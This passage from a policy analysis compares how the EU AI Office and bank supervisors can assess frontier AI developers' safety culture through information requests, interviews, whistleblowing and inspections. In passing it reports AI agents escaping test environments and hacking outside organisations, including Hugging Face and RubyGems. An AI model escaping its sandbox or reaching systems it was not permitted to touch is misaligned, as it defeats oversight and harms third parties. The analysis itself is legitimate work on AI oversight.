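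The better reading is therefore that a company must answer an Article 91 request whatever its title. Ignoring the first request may still carry less risk in practice than in law. Euractiv describes a two-step process in which a company that does not answer risks a fine only after the Commission has sent a second request. But WSGR Data Advisor warns providers that failure to comply with a request may trigger enforcement, and advises them to set up procedures for legal review and accuracy checks before one arrives. A company that ignored a "simple request" could at least argue that the title was misleading, though the AI Office could prevent this by changing the title.

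### The first requests

The first requests were made on 24 August 2026, the date Mätzler gives. Some published accounts give later dates, mostly because journalists dated the requests by their announcement. Virkkunen disclosed them in an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August, saying they had been made that week. The Commission confirmed them publicly on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

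Many reports say that more than 30 companies received requests, and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) places them in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv, however, connects this figure with questions about copyright, including questions to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. The Commission sent questions about safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models. This is consistent with Mätzler's account, in which providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission has not published the number or names of the developers who received the safety and security questions.

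Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how they protect their models, digitally and physically, against theft by humans or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The question about outside recommendations comes closest to safety culture. A company can answer it with a flow chart, but it could also list each recommendation from the past year, with the action it took and how long that took. The Australian panel's evidence on slow responses to internal audits consisted of much the same information.

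The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 14 October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. In Dublin that day, Virkkunen listed the topics of the AI Office's requests without naming any company. According to Constantin, she had told the scientific panel five days earlier that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The topics match those of August. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among the original recipients, or the AI Office may have written to them later, after judging their voluntary documents insufficient. "Investigating" may be too strong a word, because AFP had described information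 requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

### Whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the two incidents because both happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. A Commission official replied anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny, which relays both comments, adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so on this view the Act is enforceable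 in the OpenAI incident.

The Commission has taken a broader position elsewhere. It told the news site Tech Policy Press that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The two statements are consistent if the duties begin early and the Commission chooses to enforce them only after something reaches the market, but it could change that policy. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

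The dispute may matter less for information requests. Article 91 allows the Commission to assess the compliance of "the provider", and OpenAI and Anthropic both have other models on the EU market. If a company tests all its models in similar environments, the escape of an unreleased model is evidence of how well the company manages the risks of its released ones. The AI Office could ask for the incident report on that basis without settling whether the escape broke the law. Scannell's objection would be stronger if the Commission tried to fine a company for the escape, or demanded records about a research model unconnected to any product.

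A demand for records also works only if the regulator knows there is something to ask about. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes Ruby code. Since the Commission treats the report as required, it must consider at least some testing incidents to fall under the Act. But the AI Office could not have sent a precise request about the RubyGems incident in June if it had never heard of the incident. In October, members of the scientific panel warned Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews as relayed by Bot Mutiny.

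### Whether Article 91 can reach safety culture

Articles 53 and 55 are linked to culture through Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter, which concerns how a company divides responsibility for systemic risk. The articles themselves do not mention culture. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring those who own them, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Banks use a similar division. Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and to take appropriate measures so that the people responsible take "a reasoned and balanced approach to risk", as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) summarises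 it.

A signatory relies on the code to show that it complies with Article 55. Assessing its compliance therefore includes checking whether it follows Measure 8.3, and the AI Office can argue that it needs information about the company's culture to do so. A company could object that the code is only one way of meeting the law, so a poor risk culture is not itself a breach of the Act. That is correct, but the information only has to help the AI Office assess compliance. A company that offers the code as proof of compliance would have a weak case for refusing to answer questions about part of it.

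The code also gives examples of a healthy risk culture, which the AI Office could use to ask fairly precise questions. The table pairs five of these examples with records that the Office could request.

| Sign of a healthy risk culture | Records to request | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone on risk | Messages from executives to staff about the safety framework | Whether staff believe them |
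| Staff can challenge decisions | Papers and messages about one launch, including objections | Objections that nobody wrote down |
| Incentives discourage excessive risk | Bonus criteria and reporting lines of safety staff | How managers apply the criteria |
| Anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns | Survey questions, response rates and results by team | Topics the company left out |
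| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | A log of reports with dates and outcomes | Concerns that staff kept to themselves |

A request for the executive's bonus plan was hard to justify under the Act alone, but the plan now has an obvious connection to compliance. The AI Office could also ask for written explanations, since Article 91 covers information as well as documents. It probably could not make a company carry out a new survey, because a duty to supply information does not clearly include a duty to create evidence by questioning thousands of employees. It can still ask whether a signatory has ever surveyed its staff and, if not, how else the company knows that they feel able to speak up.

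Official guidance on Measure 8.3, on risk culture, remains thin. The European Commission's report on Commitment 8, published in late October 2026, concentrates on Measure 8.1, where the need for clarification seemed greatest. It provides a detailed checklist for that measure only, and for risk culture it offers priorities for implementation. It is easy to establish from documents that a company lacks a risk committee, but much harder to say when reluctance to contradict the chief executive becomes a failure to promote a healthy risk culture. A company can fairly ask what standard the AI Office has in mind.

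All of this applies only to companies that have signed the code. The European Commission lists 21 that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small developers whose models do not fall under the rules on systemic risk, so the safety chapter has little effect on them. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes Measure 8.3. Meta refused to sign any of the code, and the first list, published in 2025, included no Chinese developers, as TechInformed reported. The current list still does not include Meta or the best-known Chinese developers.

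Companies outside the code have the same legal duties and may show compliance in other appropriate ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission warned in its July 2025 guidelines that these companies may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Meta could therefore face more questions than Google and still have stronger grounds for refusing those about culture. The AI Office would have to argue that nobody can properly assess and reduce systemic risk in a company where staff are afraid to report it. That argument is sensible and the history of bank failures supports it, but a court would have to read it into Article 55's general wording. A signatory that disliked such questions could also leave the code, since the Act does not require anyone to stay.

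Even where the power clearly applies, the company has time to prepare its answer. Suppose the AI Office asks a signatory who objected to the launch of a particular model and what happened next. The company's lawyers might reply, accurately, that several employees raised concerns and that the launch committee considered them before approving the launch. A Dutch bank examiner who received that answer would ask one of the employees how thoroughly the committee had considered the concerns, but Article 91 only allows the AI Office to send another written request.

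## Interviews with staff and managers

A company's managers and lawyers agree on the wording of a written answer before sending it. In an interview, an official can question the person who did the work and follow up at once on a vague reply. Bank supervisors generally have a legal right to conduct such interviews. The AI Office has a more limited right, which covers some AI systems but not models, although the decisions that reveal most about a frontier AI developer's safety culture concern models.

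### Four kinds of legal interview

Regulators question people in four main ways: under oath, in compulsory interviews, by consent and during inspections. The categories overlap, since an official can also compel someone to testify under oath. The interviewee's main concerns are whether they have to answer and what happens if they lie.

US bank examiners can put people under oath in an ordinary examination. Section 1820(c), published by govinfo, lets the federal banking agencies take sworn testimony on any matter concerning a bank's affairs or ownership, in routine examinations as well as investigations of possible breaches. It does not limit whose testimony they take. Section 481, in govinfo's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, is narrower. It lets examiners question "any of the officers and agents" of a national bank under oath, and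 for affiliates it adds directors and employees. A lawyer could argue that Congress deliberately left a national bank's ordinary employees out of section 481, but this matters little in practice because the agencies can rely on section 1820(c).

An oath makes lying riskier, since a knowingly false answer can be perjury. It also makes people careful, so a loan officer under oath will probably stick to what they can prove and leave out their impressions, which are much of what examiners need to assess culture. Neither section requires examiners to use the oath, so they can keep it for interviews where they expect someone to lie.

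A compulsory interview is one that a person must by law attend and answer. The UK's rules are in sections 171 to 173 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, part of *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations* (2020). How many people an investigator can summon depends on the type of investigation:

- Section 171 covers general investigations of a firm. The investigator can summon anyone connected with the firm, including current and former employees, and ask whatever the investigator reasonably considers relevant.
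- Section 172 covers investigations of particular suspected breaches. The investigator can also summon people with no connection to the firm, if this is "necessary or expedient".
- Section 173 covers suspected offences such as insider dealing. The investigator can summon anyone who may have relevant information and require all the help that person can reasonably give.

A court can treat someone who refuses without a reasonable excuse as if they were in contempt. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a materially false answer commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison.

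Section 171 suits a culture assessment best, because a general investigation can examine how a firm conducts its business, and the regulator needs only a good reason to open one, not a suspected breach. However, the regulator must appoint an investigator and tell the firm in writing why it has done so. Under section 175, the regulator can require a current or former employee to explain a document the firm has produced, without opening an investigation. For example, a supervisor who had obtained a credit committee's papers could ask the analyst who wrote them what an ambiguous sentence meant.

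Article 11 of Regulation 1024/2013 (EUR-Lex) lets the ECB require written or oral explanations from banks, people who belong to them, their outsourcing contractors and the staff of any of these. The ECB can interview anyone else only with that person's consent. A bank's current risk manager therefore has to explain how the bank reached a decision if the ECB asks, while one who resigned last year can probably decline. The ECB must adopt a decision before it opens such an investigation, but it doesn't need to suspect a breach as long as the investigation serves its supervisory tasks.

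Under Article 12, ECB inspectors have the same rights inside a bank's offices. Their questions there tend to come from what they are reading. For example, an inspector who finds two versions of a risk report can ask the person who wrote it why the second is milder. That person has had no time to prepare an answer, which helps the inspector, but colleagues may be listening.

### What EU law on AI allows

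Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act give the European Commission's AI Office no power to interview anyone at a model developer. Under Article 91, the company answers requests for information through its authorised representatives or lawyers. The closest thing to an interview is the "structured dialogue" under Article 92, which covers model evaluations. The AI Office may hold this dialogue with the developer before requesting access to a model, to discuss its internal testing, safeguards and other procedures. The dialogue could include a call with the people who ran the tests, but the company decides who joins, and the AI Office cannot insist on a particular tester or on speaking to one alone.

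During an inspection concerning an AI system such as ChatGPT, AI Office officials can ask the company, its representatives or its staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers (Article 75a(4)(d), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The questions must relate to the subject matter and purpose of the inspection, which the officials must tell the company.

Suppose inspectors want to know whether ChatGPT makes clear to users that they are talking to a machine. They could ask an engineer why the notice telling users this disappeared from one version of the app, who approved the change and whether anyone objected. The answers would reveal something about how the company makes decisions. If the engineer then mentioned that the manager who approved the change had also cut short the safety tests of a new model, the inspectors would struggle to pursue it on the spot, because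 the tests have little to do with the notice. The AI Office could probably still cite the remark in a written request about the model, because Article 75a(8) restricts information from an inspection to the purposes of the AI Act, which also covers the duties of model developers.

The wording leaves two other points unsettled. Article 75a(4) covers remote inspections as well as visits, and it requires the premises to be in the EU but not the staff. The AI Office could argue that this lets it question an engineer in San Francisco by video, though it would have little means of making the engineer answer. The article also sets no penalty for employees who stay silent, wherever they are, and mentions fines only as something the officials must explain to the company.

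The Commission has a separate interview power under the Digital Services Act. Article 68, in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88) — Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement*, allows it to interview any person who consents about a suspected infringement and to record the conversation. Since the Commission has designated ChatGPT under that Act, it could in principle invite OpenAI's current and former employees to discuss, for example, a flawed risk assessment of ChatGPT's search function. Such interviews would be of limited use for judging how OpenAI handles its models, because officials could not use the answers to enforce the AI Act unless OpenAI agreed.

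Interviews by consent are a standard part of EU enforcement law. The Commission has had the power to conduct them in competition cases since 2004, under the clause in Better Regulation's *Article 19 Power to take statements*. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)* contains a nearly identical clause from the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital companies. The EU's legislators had this model but did not include a similar clause in Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. The omission does not forbid a tester from talking to the AI Office, but the tester cannot cite an article of the AI Act as the basis for the conversation, which may matter if the employer objects.

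### How culture interviews differ from taking evidence

Most published rules on regulatory interviews are about building a case. One example is *ENFG 2 Conduct of typical enforcement investigations* (2025), guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA normally compels people to answer even if they would have come willingly, because it considers this fairer, more transparent and more efficient. Mondaq's *The regulatory arsenal of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority* also describes compelled interviews as the most common type. Interviewees might lose their careers, so it is sensible that they may bring a lawyer and receive a copy of any recording, and that the FCA explains, where appropriate, how it could use their answers against them.

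In a culture interview, most interviewees have done nothing wrong, and the assessor is looking for habits that the whole group may take for granted. Dutch and Irish supervisors asked people to describe how a particular decision was made and then compared the accounts. To do the same at an AI developer, an assessor would need the freedom to ask open questions, speak to junior staff, exclude the company's lawyer from interviews and avoid attributing remarks to individuals. Statutes written for enforcement provide some of these conditions and hinder others.

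An open-ended question such as "What happens here when a test result is inconvenient?" is useful in a culture assessment but has no obvious link to a suspected breach. A US bank examiner can ask it because the answer concerns the bank's affairs, and the ECB can because checking a bank's governance is one of its tasks. An AI Office inspector would have to connect it to the subject of the inspection. The Office could make this easier by defining that subject broadly, for instance as how a company ensures that a chatbot meets the transparency rules, including how it deals with staff who report failures. A company might challenge a very broad definition in court.

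Junior testers are more likely than managers to know what happened to the last person who raised a concern. The bank laws and Article 75a(4)(d) all allow officials to question ordinary employees. Article 91 does not, so a model developer can have its most senior and best-prepared people answer all the questions.

**The company's lawyer.** Employees are unlikely to criticise their manager in front of the company's lawyer. The FCA allows interviewees to bring their own lawyer but may refuse one who has a conflict of interest or must disclose what they hear to someone else, including the employer. The FCA's *Enforcement Guide (Amendment) Instrument 2026* (2026), which took effect on 31 July, left this rule unchanged. *The FCA has revamped its Enforcement Guide*, by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that the FCA has increasingly objected to lawyers who act for both the firm and the employee.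 Many firms now arrange independent lawyers for employees. This may help less than it appears to, because firms also arrange for the two sets of lawyers to share confidential information without losing legal privilege. Article 75a does not specify whether AI Office inspectors can exclude a company's lawyer, and a developer will almost certainly want one present.

A supervisor who wants candid answers has to promise staff that their managers will not learn who said what. Formal proceedings make that promise difficult to keep. In Britain, the regulator can generally use a compelled statement as evidence, although the law limits its use in criminal cases against the person who made it. The ECB may base decisions only on objections that the bank has had a chance to comment on, and the bank can see the ECB's file, except for confidential information. The ECB can therefore use an unattributed remark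 to decide where to look, but it needs other evidence before it acts. The AI Office faces a similar problem with AI systems, because companies have a right of access to its file. Its inspectors may record answers but do not have to, so they could at least take notes without names. Even that may not protect a member of a small safety team. If only six people tested a model, everyone who was there will recognise the speaker from a detailed account of an argument about the tests.

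| Power | Open questions | Junior staff | Company's lawyer | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examination | Any matter in the bank's affairs | Yes | Not addressed in sections 481 and 1820(c) | Agency may preserve sworn testimony |
| UK sections 171 to 173 | Relevant to the investigation | Yes | FCA may exclude | Statements can become evidence |
| ECB, Article 11 | Anything its supervisory tasks require | Yes | Not addressed | Bank can see the file, except confidential information |
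| AI Act, Article 75a(4)(d) | Only the subject of the inspection | Yes | Not addressed | Officials may record answers; company can see the file |
| Digital Services Act, Article 68 | Only the suspected infringement | If they consent | Not addressed | Commission may record the interview |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | No interview power | No | No interview power | No interview power |

The case for making culture interviews compulsory is less clear. Suppose thirty people tested a model and ten believe objecting to a launch would harm their careers. Those ten may also be the least willing to meet a regulator. If so, a regulator relying on voluntary interviews would hear mainly from the other twenty and get too favourable a picture. Compulsion lets the regulator choose whom to interview. It also gives employees an excuse for attending, since the law requires it. But a frightened employee can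 comply and still reveal very little.

It would probably be best to require the company to make available the people the regulator selects, during working hours and without a manager present, but to let each person decline to answer. The regulator would learn how many people declined and in which teams, which is useful evidence. US examiners and the ECB could work this way under their existing powers by not insisting on answers. The AI Office could do so when inspecting an AI system, but for a model it would need the developer's agreement.

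### The proposal to interview AI developers' staff

Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments interview the staff of frontier AI developers. When EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026, they provided for questions to staff only during inspections of AI systems.

Academic researchers have since interviewed scientists from these companies, with protections for their anonymity. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 40-to-60-minute interviews held in August and September 2025. The participants included seven research scientists at frontier AI companies and four who had left such companies. The interviewers began by explaining how they would protect anonymity and asked for verbal consent. The published list of participants gives these scientists' jobs and types of employer but doesn't name the companies. The questions covered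 how AI might automate AI research, how companies decide what to deploy, and which safeguards and regulatory limits might help.

A government programme could reuse much of this design, including the short interviews, the opening explanation and the way of describing participants, but officials could not assume that people would be equally frank. The academics asked mainly about the future of the field, which many scientists enjoy discussing. A government official would ask who objected to the employer's last launch, and might work for the agency that can fine the employer. The academics' participants had also agreed to take part, so their willingness to talk is weak evidence about colleagues who would have refused.

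A government interviewer would therefore need to separate the interviews from enforcement as far as the law allows. For example, outside experts could conduct the interviews and give the regulator only the combined findings. Article 75a(7) lets the AI Office appoint independent experts to help it monitor AI systems, and these could include organisational psychologists. But the Office must share information from such monitoring with the relevant national authorities, so the experts would have to remove identifying details before giving the Office their findings.

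### Whistleblower channels

Staff can also approach the regulator themselves. The AI Office has a secure and confidential tool that lets people who work with AI providers report possible breaches, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. According to the same article, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. An employee's report might have reached the AI Office earlier, and with more detail than the company chose to publish.

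Whistleblowers can also make written requests much more effective by telling the AI Office which records exist. If an employee names a chat channel and the week an argument took place there, the Office can request those specific messages. The company then has to produce them, so the case no longer depends on the whistleblower's account.

Whistleblowers' protection depends on where they work and what they report. In the EU, a 2019 whistleblowing directive protects current and former workers, including contractors, from retaliation when they report breaches of certain EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. The directive works through member states' national laws, so it will protect an engineer in Paris much more than one in San Francisco, whose American employer could dismiss them under American law.

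California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects a narrower group, employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. SB 53 would not protect a product manager who saw colleagues ignore a tester's warning, though California's general whistleblower law might. SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a recipient of reports, so a Californian engineer who used the Office's tool could not count on that law either.

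New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions. Employees there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects current and former employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Even with excellent protection for whistleblowers, their reports could not replace interviews, because the people who report are not a representative sample. Three reports from a company of 3,000 people could come from the only three who are unhappy, or from the only three who were not afraid to report. A company where staff trust the reporting system may even produce more reports than one where they have given up. An assessor also needs to hear from people who see no problem, because the most dangerous habit may be one that everyone considers normal and therefore no one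 reports.

### Confidentiality agreements

AI developers have good reasons to require confidentiality, since a departing researcher could take valuable secrets to a competitor. But a broad agreement can also keep people from describing how the company treats safety. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After the terms became public, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from most of these promises. The case matters for culture assessments because former employees, who have no manager to fear, are often the best placed to speak openly.

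Compulsory powers largely solve the problem of confidentiality duties that deter staff from speaking. Under Regulation 1024/2013, professional secrecy rules do not excuse a person from giving the ECB information it requires, and supplying that information does not count as a breach of secrecy. An employee can therefore answer without working out what their contract allows. Someone who speaks voluntarily has no such general protection. For example, a tester at a model developer who accepted an informal invitation from the AI Office would have to rely on whistleblower law or the company's permission.

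Whistleblower laws override some confidentiality agreements. SB 53 forbids developers to make or enforce contracts that prevent the disclosures it protects, and under the EU directive workers cannot sign away their right to report. Both laws cover reports of breaches, and SB 53 also covers reports of serious dangers. Much of the evidence about a developer's culture concerns neither. For example, a researcher might tell an assessor that "people here stop raising objections after their first year". This is important, but it is not a report of a breach or a specific danger, so these laws may not protect the researcher if their contract forbids discussing internal matters with outsiders.

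The AI Office could reduce the problem without new legislation. Before any voluntary interviews, it could ask a developer to confirm in writing that it will not enforce confidentiality or non-disparagement terms against current or former staff who take part. It could also request the company's standard employment and exit agreements under Article 91. For a company that has signed the Code of Practice, these agreements bear directly on whether staff can raise concerns freely. They already exist and are short enough for a lawyer to read in an afternoon.

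## Inspections on company premises and attendance at board meetings

Officials who spend several weeks in a company's offices, with access to its files, can find evidence they would not have known to request in writing. Bank supervisors routinely inspect premises, and in some countries the law also lets them attend board meetings. The AI Office gained a power of inspection in July 2026, but only for supervising AI systems, and it has no right to attend board meetings.

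### How the ECB inspects a bank

Article 12 of Regulation 1024/2013 allows the ECB to conduct "all necessary on-site inspections" at the business premises of the banks it supervises. It must adopt a decision first, but it does not need to suspect a breach. Most inspections are set out in a plan that the ECB draws up at least once a year.

The ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018) divides the process into eight steps, from the first letter to the bank's plan for fixing what the inspectors found. The letter names the head of mission, who leads the inspection, and states the inspection's subject and purpose. It usually arrives a few weeks ahead, with at least five working days' notice. The inspectors then make a first request for information, typically for an organisation chart and the bank's written procedures in the area concerned. Next, the head of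 mission explains the plan to a senior manager at a kick-off meeting, and the fieldwork begins. The ECB can also inspect without notice, but under the guide it does so only for incidents that need immediate action.

Members of the team that supervises the bank day to day may join the inspection, but the head of mission must come from outside that team and so has no earlier judgement of the bank to defend.

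During the fieldwork, inspectors interview staff, test samples of files and have read-only access to all the relevant computer systems. They also do "walk-throughs", in which they follow a process from start to finish to see whether the bank does what its procedures describe. For example, a bank's rules might require an independent risk opinion before the credit committee approves a large loan. Inspectors who trace one loan through the bank's systems might find that the analyst wrote the opinion the day after the committee approved the loan. They would not have seen this from the written procedure and the minutes alone. Such a discovery is also good evidence about the bank's risk culture, which is among the things inspectors should take into account under the guide.

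The inspectors grade each finding from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact), and the grade can reflect harm to governance as well as to the bank's finances. The bank receives a draft report, discusses it at an exit meeting and has two weeks to comment in writing. After the final report, the ECB sends either a letter with recommendations or a decision with binding measures. Ordinary inspections usually lead to recommendations. The regular supervisory team then monitors the bank's response until the work is complete. This monitoring also provides evidence about the bank's culture, since repeatedly missing its own deadlines suggests that it does not take bad news seriously.

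The ECB is making inspections shorter. *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026) reports that the average time from kick-off to final report fell from 33 weeks in 2025 to 29 weeks in 2026. Fieldwork typically takes 4 to 16 weeks. Reports are 20% shorter on average, and the ECB plans to use more short, targeted investigations, keeping intensive ones for larger and more complex risks or broader reviews. Banks will learn of problems sooner, but inspectors who look at a single loan portfolio are less likely to notice that managers also overrule risk staff in other departments. Members of the regular supervisory team now join inspections and may partly make up for this, because they know the rest of the bank.

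### Examiners based at the largest US banks

US agencies must generally examine each bank on site every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is smaller and in good condition. According to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*, a new rule could move nearly 200 more banks to the 18-month cycle. In an ordinary examination, much as in Europe, the agency requests documents, works at the bank, meets with management and sends the board a confidential report.

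The largest banks are too complex to supervise through annual visits, so the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has long based teams of examiners at them all year. These examiners read committee papers as they come out and learn which managers others defer to. If a risk report is late three months in a row, they can go and ask why. An examiner who visited once a year would see all twelve monthly reports but might never learn that some came too late to influence a decision.

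However, examiners who work on a company's premises can still overlook important problems. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's London office lost roughly $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. A US Senate inquiry found that the regular reports the OCC received from the bank had shown repeated breaches of the traders' risk limits, but the OCC had not followed them up or asked why the bank tolerated them.

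Long postings can also make examiners too sympathetic to the bank, a problem known as regulatory capture. The usual remedy is to rotate examiners between banks, but this loses some of the familiarity that makes resident examiners useful. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for not requiring the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate, as Sanneh reported in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (2026).

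In 2026 US agencies began to reduce this kind of supervision. In September the head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, announced that he was limiting the number of days examiners can spend at banks (Sanneh, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*, 2026). In August the OCC and the FDIC had adopted standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit "lookbacks", or reviews of past conduct (Sanneh, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, 2026). The August standards probably affect the supervision of culture more than the limit on days does, because an examiner who notices that junior staff never contradict their manager may now have to explain how that could lead to a material loss. Congress has not narrowed the statutes that let examiners look into all of a bank's affairs, so the agencies still have nearly unlimited powers.

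Another change may increase the need for visits. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that US regulators decided in July to restrict how they send and store highly sensitive information from examinations, partly by reviewing it at the bank. They will also tell banks within 72 hours if such data is compromised. On-site review would also suit AI developers, who have reason to worry about sending a regulator the details of their security or of a model's dangerous capabilities. Officials could read those records on the company's screens and take away only their notes. But this requires time on the premises, which Gould's limit reduces at banks.

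### Supervisors at board meetings

Bank supervisors who want to attend a board meeting rely either on a statute that mentions meetings or on a general duty to cooperate.

Section 44 of the German Banking Act allows the supervisor to send representatives to a bank's shareholder and supervisory board meetings, where they may speak. The supervisor can also require the bank to call such a meeting and put a subject on the agenda. The section does not mention the management board, whose executives make most of the decisions that a culture assessment would examine.

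Section 36 of India's Banking Regulation Act allows the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, to send officers to observe any meeting of a bank's board, or of a committee or other body set up by the board. The Reserve Bank can require the bank to let the officers speak, and they report back on what they saw. It must first be satisfied that this is necessary, for example to protect depositors or in the public interest, but it does not need to suspect an offence.

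In the Netherlands, DNB asks to attend board meetings. Article 5:20 of the Dutch General Administrative Law Act supports the request by obliging people to give supervisory officials the cooperation they can reasonably demand. To refuse, a board would have to argue that the request was unreasonable, which is difficult for a bank whose supervisor is already assessing its leadership. This approach is more open to dispute than the German one, but also more flexible, because DNB can ask to attend whichever meeting matters, including a meeting of the executives.

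Regulation 1024/2013 gives the ECB no express right to attend board meetings. But Article 9 lets the ECB instruct national supervisors to use powers that national law gives them and the regulation does not give the ECB. The ECB could therefore probably instruct the German supervisor to use section 44 at a large German bank.

None of these laws specifies how often supervisors may attend. The published culture reviews suggest that they rarely do. The Irish reviewers, for instance, watched ten executive meetings across five banks. The right can still be valuable even if rarely used, because the board knows that supervisors may ask to attend at any time and that refusing would be hard.

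DNB responds to the objection that an observer changes the meeting by concentrating on how the group works and using the meeting only to check a view it has already formed. This is a reasonable answer for habits that people find hard to suppress. A chair who normally interrupts the head of risk will probably do so in front of an observer, and colleagues who are used to staying silent will not suddenly become confident critics. The answer is less convincing for the content of the discussion, because directors can settle a difficult subject beforehand and then discuss it politely in front of the observer. Supervisors can partly guard against this by reading the minutes of meetings they did not attend, which should show whether directors ask hard questions only when someone is watching.

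The right to speak can cause problems whether or not the supervisor uses it. If a German supervisor says nothing while a bank's board approves a risky acquisition that later fails, the directors can point out that the supervisor heard the whole discussion and did not object. If the supervisor does object, the board may simply follow the advice, and the supervisor learns little about how the board would have decided alone. For a culture assessment, it is therefore better if the observer stays silent and everyone agrees beforehand that silence does not mean approval.

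### When the AI Office may inspect

Article 75a(4) of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the AI Office carry out "all necessary remote or on-site inspections" to supervise AI systems. It is less clear whether the Office must first suspect a breach, as it must before opening a formal investigation. Article 75a(4) requires inspectors to tell the company the purpose of "the investigation", which suggests that one is already open.

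The better reading is that the AI Office can inspect a company without suspecting a breach. Article 75a(2) lets it carry out inspections before it starts an investigation. The rules on court approval also refer to an "investigation or inspection", and the rules on daily penalties list the two separately. But the inspection must still be necessary for supervising compliance with the Act. Not having visited a company before would therefore be a weak reason for an AI Office inspection, although it would be a normal reason for a bank examination.

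The AI Office must inform the national market surveillance authority before it inspects, but it has no duty to warn the company. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the underlying EU rules on market surveillance provide for unannounced inspections. The Office may also ask a national authority to inspect on its behalf, and the national officials then use their powers under national law.

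| | ECB, Articles 12 and 13 | AI Office, Article 75a |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whatever its supervisory tasks require | Compliance of the AI systems it supervises |
| Notice to the company | Usually a few weeks, but none where the inspection requires it | None required |
| Records | Inspectors may examine and copy books and records | Inspectors may examine and copy books, data and other relevant material on any medium |
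| Sealing | National authorities, if someone opposes the inspection | AI Office inspectors, as far as the inspection requires |
| Court approval | Where national law requires it | Where national law requires it |
| Result | Graded findings and a plan to fix them | No set form of report |

Inside the company's EU premises, the AI Office's inspectors have much the same access to records as the ECB's. They can read internal messages and test results as well as formal documents, provided the material is relevant to their task, and they can question staff about it. They can also seal rooms and records during the inspection to prevent anyone from removing files. Sealing works for paper records, but if a company keeps its chat messages on a cloud service, sealing an office in Dublin does not stop an administrator in San Francisco from deleting them. The AI Office would therefore be wise to order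 the company to retain data at the same time.

Some EU countries require a judge's permission before officials may enter premises, and in those countries the AI Office must apply for it. The Office may also apply as a precaution, in case the company resists. The judge promptly checks that the planned coercive measures are "neither arbitrary nor excessive", and may ask why the Office suspects a breach and how serious the breach would be. The judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or ask for the Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the decision to inspect.

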